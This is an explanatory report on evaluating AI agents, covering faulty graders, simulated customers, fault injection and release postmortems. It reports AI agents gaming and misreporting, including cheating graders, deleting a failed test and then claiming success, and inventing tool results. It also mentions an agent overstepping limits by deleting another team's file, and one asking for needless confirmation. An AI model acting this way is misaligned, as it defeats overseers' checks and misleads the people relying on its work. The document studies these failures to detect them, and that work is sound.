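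Some failures would probably still be hard to grade. In one conversation, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores only the last reply can't determine whether the cart contains milk. It also needs the cart's contents and the earlier messages.

### When the expert's standards change

All these calculations treat the expert's labels as the truth, but careful people miss things and disagree. Zhang and colleagues asked two people to label the same 80 conversations independently. They agreed on 72 of them, or 90%, which gives a kappa of only 0.61 because defects were rare. One person found 15 bad conversations and the other found 9, with 8 in common. In seven of the eight disagreements, one of them had missed a real defect. A judge that caught those defects would score lower if its developer had only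 the labels of the person who missed them.

The same person's labels can also change over time, because of the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues reported in 2024. Suppose the support manager accepts "someone will reply soon" in her first 60 handoffs. She then reads several conversations in which customers wrote back angrily two days later, and starts failing handoffs that use the phrase. Her labels now follow two standards, and no judge can match both. The developer might waste days rewriting a prompt that was fine.

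Husain and Shankar recommend adding the new rule to the rubric and relabelling the affected examples. They suggest that most small and medium-sized companies have a single expert set the standard, since several people of equal authority may never agree on one. If a company needs several experts, they recommend that each label the same examples separately before discussing them, so that the disagreements show where the rubric is vague. Scores from before and after a change in the standard also can't be compared directly. For example, the share of failed handoffs could rise in the month that the manager stops accepting "soon", even if the agent hasn't changed.

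Shifting criteria are a real problem for the view that evals are unit tests, but much less of one when an eval checks a fixed rule like the $100 limit.

### Faulty graders

Code can also be a bad grader. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After fixes to these problems and a switch to a less constrained harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from the harness, so the grading errors may account for only part of it.

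Some graders penalize agents for following instructions. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that stopped at the target therefore failed and did worse than models that ignored it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a task could require a script without specifying where to save it, while its tests checked only one location. Anthropic advises that if a strong model fails all of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than impossible.

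The hardest cases are those where the agent finds a solution that nobody considered when writing the grader. Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, the customer got a better result than the expected answer would have given, though an airline might object to the loophole. Similarly, the refund agent could please a customer by refunding $140 for the kettle in two halves, but the shop counts that as a failure. Whether a loophole is acceptable depends on what the policy's owner intended, and a grader can enforce that intention only if it is written down.

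### Agents that pass by cheating

An agent can also satisfy a grader without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If the shop's eval checks only that a support ticket is marked as resolved, an agent could pass by marking it resolved without helping the customer. The problem is common in formal evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

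Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, including one for reward hacking that covers 20 models. The rates below are the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates for both Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and the rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

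| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. The test also counts behavior other than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

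How often agents cheat also depends on their circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A low cheating rate for a single agent may therefore not hold for a group working on a shared task.

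Agents cheat in real use as well as in tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. A grader that only checked whether the remaining tests passed would have approved the work.

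The best protection is to keep the grader out of the agent's reach and check the result in a way the agent can't easily fake. For the coding agent, that means running a separate copy of the original tests, and for the refund agent, querying the payment records as well as the ticket's status. People also need to read some of the runs that passed, because a successful cheat gets a passing score. Software can help find cheating in transcripts, but NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own tool may miss cases, even though people confirmed every case it reported. An LLM judge is especially likely to miss cheating if its labelled examples contain only honest mistakes, so the team should add every cheat it finds to the judge's development or test set.

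## Whether simulated users can stand in for real ones

Simulated users let developers test a support agent before it has any real customers. The score then depends on the behavior of both the agent and the model playing the customer.

### How τ-bench runs a conversation

Yao and colleagues built τ-bench at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. The benchmark's retail tasks use a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, with 15 tools for reading or changing it. The agent gets the tools and a policy document. A second model plays the customer and gets an instruction that the agent can't see. Like a real customer, this model sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls.

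In one task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The policy allows only the return or the exchange, not both. Her instructions are to choose whichever saves more money and to ask how much each would save. So the only correct outcome is a $54.04 return of the bottle. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and searches the agent's messages for both savings figures.

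A similar task for the shop's refund agent might use this instruction:

```text
You are Ana Ruiz. Your $140 kettle arrived broken and you want
your money back. You know your email address but not your order
number. If the agent won't refund $140, ask for two payments of
$70. If it still refuses, agree to wait for a person.
You are impatient and write short messages.
```

The expected ending is an empty refund table and one request for the kettle in a person's queue.

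The model playing Ana opens by complaining about a broken kettle and gives her email address when the agent asks for it. The agent then calls one tool to verify her identity and another to look up her orders, which lists the mug and the kettle. It replies that a person has to approve any refund above $100. Following the hidden instruction for this refusal, the simulated Ana asks for two payments of $70 instead. A good agent refuses again and offers to pass the request to a person. She agrees, and the agent calls the handoff tool, which adds an entry to the queue. The model playing Ana then outputs a marker that ends the conversation.

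The database matches the expected one, so the grader passes the trial. If the agent had paid $70 twice, the refund table would contain two unwanted entries, and the trial would fail even if the conversation had been pleasant.

The conversation may go differently in the next trial because both models' outputs vary. The database check allows for this, and pass^k measures how reliably the agent handles the same request across different conversations. But like any outcome check, the database check can miss a rule broken along the way, such as the agent processing a return without the customer's confirmation.

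### What τ²-bench changed

The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk, but a phone company's support agent often has to ask the customer to do something. τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated customer tools too. The new telecom tasks include a mock phone, so the model playing the customer can check the status bar or turn off airplane mode when the agent asks. The customer's reports then depend on the state of the phone.

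Code generates these tasks by combining small problems. Each problem has one function that causes it (by turning on airplane mode, for example), one that fixes it, and one that checks whether service has returned. The combinations produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. Code also confirms that each task is solvable and that every step of the solution is necessary.

Much of the difficulty came from talking to a customer. When the agent controlled the phone itself instead of talking to a customer, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini.

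Barres and colleagues also had people look for mistakes by the simulated customer. They found mistakes in 20 of 50 retail conversations, including 6 where the mistake made the task impossible. At that rate, even a perfect agent would fail about one retail conversation in eight. In telecom, the simulated customer made mistakes in 8 of 50 conversations, and 3 of those made the task impossible. The drop from 20 to 8 is good evidence that tools help a simulated customer make fewer mistakes, but the drop from 6 to 3 in impossible tasks could easily be chance.

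Agents have since improved a lot on these benchmarks. The table's 2024 and 2025 scores come from the two papers. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) and LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* both rank Claude Opus 4.6 first, and LLM Reference's *tau-bench* gives the scores for Kolibri-1, a model from Aleph Alpha.

| Year | Agent's model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | 35% | – |
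| 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 74% | 56% | 34% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | – | 99.3% |
| 2026 | Kolibri-1 | 69.9% | 76.7% | 94.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and the model playing the customer have changed over time. The telecom tasks are now too easy to separate the strongest agents, but later versions are harder. Kolibri-1 scores only 38.1% on the banking tasks of τ³-bench. *τ-Voice* tests agents on 278 spoken customer-service tasks. With background noise and varied accents, the agents keep only 30 to 45% of the capability they show in text.

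### Sierra's case for simulation

Sierra also sells simulation as part of its platform, and argues for it in *Simulations*. Each simulation consists of the agent, a simulated user and a judge. The customer's staff can create simulated users who vary in language, tone and comfort with technology. Sierra generates the first test cases from the customer's procedures, help articles, past coaching transcripts and conversation flows. Staff can rerun the tests after every change and block a release if they fail, "just like unit tests".

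The best argument for simulation is that it can't hurt a customer. The shop can have a hundred simulated customers demand two payments of $70 without losing any money. Waiting for a hundred real customers to do the same might take years. Simulation is also cheap. In the τ²-bench experiments, a conversation with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the user cost about 15 cents, so 300 of them would cost about $44.

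Sierra reports that its client companies run more than 35,000 tests a day and resolve up to 90% of their customers' requests. It doesn't compare them with companies that skip simulation, so these figures don't show how much the tests contributed to the resolution rate. Tests generated from a shop's procedures may also miss situations those procedures don't cover, such as a customer whose dog chewed the box.

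### Comparisons with real people

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested whether τ-bench's simulated customers give the same results as people. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs that varied by several points, so part of this gap may be due to chance. Even so, a team that changes its customer model and its agent at the same time could easily mistake the effect of the new customer model for an improvement in the agent.

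The choice of customer model doesn't always matter this much. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) tested a coding agent with several models as the user, and the standard deviation of its scores was at most 2.2 points. Reviewers rejected only 4 of 312 simulated replies. But they judged whether a person with the same information would reply similarly, and real users may not have that information ready.

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customers. Each participant acted out 4 of 18 tasks. There were three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent had never solved in five runs with a simulated customer to tasks it had solved every time.

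The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, compared with an average of 50% with simulated customers on this set of tasks. These averages are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

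The result for the hardest tasks is weaker evidence against simulated users than it looks. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail it five times in a row 33% of the time (0.8^5), so some tasks probably landed in the hardest group by chance. And when the success rate with simulated users is zero, the rate with real users can only be equal or higher. This doesn't explain the fall from 60% to 39%, though that level contains only three tasks.

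The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. In this table, the error is the average gap between the success rates with people and with simulated customers across the six levels:

| Participants | Success rate with people | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
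| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two US dialect groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance. A shop that tested its agent only with simulated customers would not see that the agent serves some of its real customers much worse.

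The human results also have a weakness. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the participant alone for 62% of the human failures. People acting out a task can misread or forget their instructions, whereas real customers already know what they want. The 45.2% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how the agent would do with real shoppers either.

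A larger comparison suggests more clearly that simulated customers are too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 models play the customers in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

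Their transcripts suggest why. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to volunteer names, email addresses and order numbers that a person would leave out until asked, so an agent that is bad at asking for missing details can do well in simulation.

Using a better model doesn't reliably make simulated users more like real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behavior, results and ratings matched people's. The best scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Prompting isn't an easy fix either. On 50 tasks, a prompt based on the study's findings made GPT-5-mini resemble people more in some ways but lowered its total score from 70.9 to 64.6.

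The participants also often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check. They thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those it marked as successes. A correct database is therefore poor evidence that the customer is satisfied. The disagreements don't prove the check wrong, since a customer may be happy with a refund that breaks the shop's policy.

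### Difficult customers and unfamiliar agents

If simulated customers are too cooperative, developers can try to make them more difficult. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated customers who ask for services the agent can't provide, chat about unrelated subjects, lose their temper and send unfinished messages. Extra software tracks which facts the customer has supplied and makes sure the agent eventually gets all of them, so the agent can't fail because the customer left out a fact it needed.

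Across five agents and two benchmarks, chatting lowered success rates the most, by an average of 29% relative to a cooperative customer. On τ-bench, it lowered GPT-4.1-mini's success rate from 45.5% to 39.5%. Impatience alone barely affected that agent, but combined with chatting it lowered the rate to 33.8%. All five agents apologized much more to angry customers, and Shim and colleagues think the apologies used up some of the 30 steps each agent had to finish the task.

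Difficult simulated customers can also help developers improve an agent. Shim and colleagues trained a small model on cooperative conversations, and it succeeded with 61.2% of simulated customers who asked for unavailable services. When they added difficult customers to the training, the rate rose to 85.7%. But the test customers came from the same simulator as the training customers, so the improvement may be smaller with real customers.

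Another way to make a simulator realistic is to train it on recorded conversations with real customers. But those customers were responding to the old agent, and the team wants to test a new one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes how Google checks whether a simulator stays realistic when the agent changes. Google collected more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. Without telling the shoppers, it randomly assigned each of them to either a helpful agent or one it had deliberately made confusing and bad at searching.

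The researchers then built simulators that had seen only conversations with the helpful agent, and had them talk to the bad one, which had frustrated real people. A simulator with only a written description of how to behave stayed polite and patient. One that looked up similar human conversations as it went, and another that Google had trained on human conversations, showed noticeably more frustration and rejected more suggestions. However, a program trained to tell real shoppers from simulated ones still identified nearly all the simulated conversations.

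Real conversations therefore seem to help a simulator respond to an unfamiliar agent, at least when the conversations come from the same kind of shop. General training in imitating people may not be enough. In the comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, the four models specially trained to imitate people resembled τ-bench's human customers less than most ordinary models did, which the researchers attribute to the four models' weakness at following complicated instructions.

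### Whether simulated users pick the better agent

An unrealistic simulated user would still be useful if the better agent always scored higher with it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, using 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on projects such as web apps, games and designs. Six simulators re-enacted these users with nine agents. The researchers ranked the agents by the simulated users' reactions and compared this ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

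The best simulator's ranking of nine agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the ranking from real users, which means that it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. Guessing would get 18 right on average. A simulator built on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like the real users, but its ranking had a correlation of only 0.44, or about 26 pairs in the right order. Evidently a simulator can behave more realistically and still rank agents less accurately, so a team should check for whichever it needs.

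One cause of bad rankings is that simulated users approve bad work. In one session, a user had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both images. Another left its workspace empty and delivered only text prompts for making the images in a different program. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Existing measures of realism often miss faults in simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into a user simulator, for example by telling it to approve broken work or to favor one agent. Of four earlier sets of measures, two each detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. Some of the overall scores rose when the simulated user approved broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but they designed those measures after seeing what the earlier ones missed.

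The same problem arises when the refund agent falsely confirms a refund. The simulated customer has no bank account to check, so it will probably thank the agent and end the conversation.

### Simulated tools and injected faults

The simplest stand-in for one of the agent's tools is ordinary code that works on a test database, as in τ-bench. *VISTA* (2026) uses the same approach for the tools that customers of an education service use. For example, when the agent tells a simulated customer to reschedule a lesson, the customer calls a mock tool that returns the new booking or an error message without changing the live system.

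A language model can also simulate a tool. ToolEmu, which Yao and colleagues mention as earlier work, does this to look for dangerous mistakes by agents. The developer doesn't have to program every tool, but the simulation may contradict itself. If a simulated order system returns a price of $140 for the kettle in one call and $95 in the next, that inconsistency might cause the agent to break the refund limit. Tools simulated in code are more consistent, but they can still differ from the real system. For example, a mock payment system that always responds immediately won't show how the agent behaves when the real one is slow.

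Fault injection means causing such problems on purpose. The team runs a task normally, then runs it again with a fault at a chosen point and compares the two traces. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can delay or drop messages between agents, make a tool time out or return garbled output, and imitate a model provider refusing requests because it has received too many. The tool marks each injected fault in the trace, so an engineer can follow what happened next.

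The shop's test suite already covers a payment timeout. Other faults worth injecting are:

| Injected fault | Result the grader should require |
|---|---|
| The payment system pays $40 but its reply gets lost | One refund of $40, even if the agent tries again |
| The order lookup returns a garbled price | No refund based on a guess |
| The handoff tool returns an error | No promise that a person will reply |

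The lost reply is the worst failure, because the agent gets the same timeout whether or not the customer has been paid. If it retries, the customer may be paid twice and get $80. Giving each refund a unique reference number, so that the payment system can reject duplicates, would prevent this more reliably than an instruction in the prompt.

Seyedghorban and colleagues tried their tool on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. They ran 30 tasks five times each, with and without a one-second delay at one model call. With the delay, the average slowdown was 48 seconds, but the median was about 14, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. A team would want to know how much running times differ between two runs without the delay before attributing the whole slowdown to it.

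Failures that break a rule are easier to interpret because one run is enough to show that they can happen. For example, after an injected timeout, the agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through.

### From simulated failures to real ones

A simulated failure shows that the agent can fail in that situation, unless the simulated customer or the mock tool caused the failure by doing something impossible. Someone should read the conversation to check. If their behavior was plausible, the shop has found a fault worth fixing, even if nobody knows how common it is.

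The failure rate in simulation is much harder to use. Suppose a quarter of the shop's simulated customers ask for two payments of $70, and the agent gives in to 40% of them. It then fails in 10% of simulated conversations from this fault alone. If only 1 real customer in 500 tries the trick, and the agent gives in just as often, it fails in 0.08% of real conversations. The general formula is:

overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

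Here each *w* is the share of customers of one type and each *f* is the agent's failure rate with that type. Simulation gives an estimate of each *f*, which may be wrong because real customers of that type behave differently from the simulated ones. The developer chose the simulated shares when writing the personas, so the simulation contains no information about the real shares.

The mix can even determine which of two versions looks better:

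| | Failures with cooperative customers | Failures with chatty customers | Overall, if 50% are chatty | Overall, if 10% are chatty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2% | 30% | 16% | 4.8% |
| Version B | 5% | 10% | 7.5% | 5.5% |

A team that made half its simulated customers chatty would release version B, but version A is the better choice if only 10% of real customers are chatty. Simulation can still fairly show that a new version is worse with a particular type of customer if both versions face the same tasks and the same customer model. The team will see this trade-off only if it reports results for each type of customer separately.

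Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. That would show whether simulated customers are too easy on one version of the shop's agent. But recruiting people to play chatty customers won't show the shop how many of its own customers are chatty, so it has to get that number from real conversations.

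## Whether results before release predict behaviour after release

Real conversations with a new version of an agent exist only after its release, so a team first has to judge the new version from evals, simulations and perhaps a small trial with users. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of releases that passed such checks and then went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

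Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evals of maths, coding and chat generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model felt that its behavior was slightly off, although their main concern was its tone and style. None of the release evals measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because the eval and A/B test results were good, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call".

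The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI was judging the model partly by the same ratings it had trained the model to earn. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings. Testing with real users therefore doesn't guarantee a good measurement either.

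Two days after the full release, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It also started adding sycophancy evals to its release process, and promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B results look good. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI gives no figures for how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out fine, so it's unclear how much weight their unease deserves.

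### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that each made Claude Code worse for some users. All three were changes to settings or to the harness, and the models stayed the same.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In internal evals, medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, which matched the direction of the eval results, but Anthropic had misjudged how much they would mind. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, so Anthropic changed it back to high on April 7.

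The second change, on March 26, introduced a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. Anthropic wanted to remove old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. The stored copy of the conversation would have expired by then, and a shorter conversation would take less computing to process again. Instead, the harness removed old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. With almost no record of its reasons, Claude repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also meant the stored copies couldn't be reused, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits early.

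The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so an eval that starts every task in a fresh session and runs it without a break would never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One affected only Anthropic's internal version. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version missed it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

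An ordinary unit test can catch this bug without a live model once somebody knows about it, so the failure doesn't count against unit tests in general. The test could resume a session after 61 minutes, send three messages, and check that the reasoning from the first reply is still in the prompt for the third. The hard part was thinking of that test beforehand. Anthropic later asked Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

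The third change came on April 16 with the release of Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy. Anthropic added an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

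A drop that small is easy to miss, since detecting a fall from 90% to 87% takes about 890 tasks even when both versions attempt the same ones. A team that runs many evals can also easily find one by chance. Removing the line because of the 3% drop was reasonable, but the figure is a poor estimate of the harm the line did, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of tasks or a margin of error.

### What users noticed

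Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its evals nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like one vague decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company initially implied users were largely to blame. Anthropic now says that people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the fixes possible.

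The most detailed complaint was an audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, whom LeadDev identifies as a senior director of AI at AMD. benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, posted a text with the same figures and noted that Claude had produced it from the logs. The audit needed no grader for much of this, because it simply counted tool calls in the traces:

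| Period in 2026 | Files read per edit | Edits to files the agent hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

These counts are good evidence that the agent's behavior changed in these projects, but weaker evidence of why. Most of the fall happened in February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes. The audit attributed the fall to reduced thinking, which it linked to a new setting that hid the model's reasoning. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that this setting affected only the display, but that two other changes in February would have affected how much the model thought. The work had also changed by March, when the user was running many more sessions at once across more projects. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality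 Complaints* notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

One before-and-after comparison in the audit shows very little. A script that caught the agent stopping early or avoiding responsibility fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and never before, but the user wrote the script in response to those failures, so it could hardly have fired earlier.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it will run a broad set of evals for each model on every change to the system prompt. Changes that might make the agent less intelligent will also go through a waiting period and a gradual release, which would limit the damage from faults that the evals miss.

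### Faults that begin after release

Some faults are not caused by a new version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three bugs in the company's servers. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third, in a compiler, sometimes made the system discard the most likely next token.

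The routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on August 5. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, and two days later the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Evals run before Sonnet 4's release couldn't have predicted this, because the bug didn't exist yet.

The bug would have been hard to detect at first, even with an eval on the live system. If each task uses one request and 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the pass rate can fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. The average also didn't show how badly the bug affected some users. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

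Anthropic's evals missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evals and planning to run them continuously on its production systems.

### How deployment simulation works

Many of these failures depended on something in real use that the evals didn't include. A team can include more of it by testing the new model on old conversations. In replay, the new model gets the opening of a recorded conversation and produces the next response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, turned this into a method for forecasting how often a model will misbehave. They work at OpenAI, which published the study in June 2026. The method has five steps:

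1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of these responses to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehavior and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
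5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a customer of the shop was told that a refund had gone through, and writes a week later, "I still don't have my $40." The shop deletes the old agent's reply and lets the new agent answer. A grader checks whether the new agent claims to have looked up the payment without doing so. If the agent does this in 30 of 10,000 replayed conversations, the shop forecasts a rate of 0.3% after release.

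Replay avoids the biggest weakness of simulated users, because the customers' words and the mix of easy and difficult customers are real. But it stops after one response, so the shop can't see how the customer would react. The opening also contains the old agent's messages, and a better agent might have steered the conversation elsewhere. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

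### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex. LLM judges looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The main test was GPT-5.4, which they simulated using conversations with GPT-5.2. These six results, in cases per 100,000 responses, include some of the best and worst forecasts:

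| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

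The first forecast was that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. The last forecast was that calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, would fall sharply. Instead, the rate tripled, which made it 21 times the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might produce a forecast of 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times that size, but most were much smaller.

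In OpenAI's headline result, replay correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall from one model to the next in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual set of challenging prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 (54%).

This comparison slightly overstates replay's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model failed any of the prompts. Williams and colleagues counted the resulting ties as wrong. Without those three cases, replay was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10, a gap that could easily be chance. The ties are still a real weakness, because a test that every model passes can't predict a change. A team also doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the results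 for all 27 cases matter too. Replay was right in 20 of them and the challenging prompts in 16.

The study's main preregistered test, and its most demanding comparison, was between replay and a forecast that nothing would change. Replay failed it, coming closer to the truth for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior and scoring no better on average. Replay did better in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. That split is partly automatic, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when the change is large. Replay can still be more useful, even if it is no more accurate on average, because a forecast of no change can never warn anyone of a change.

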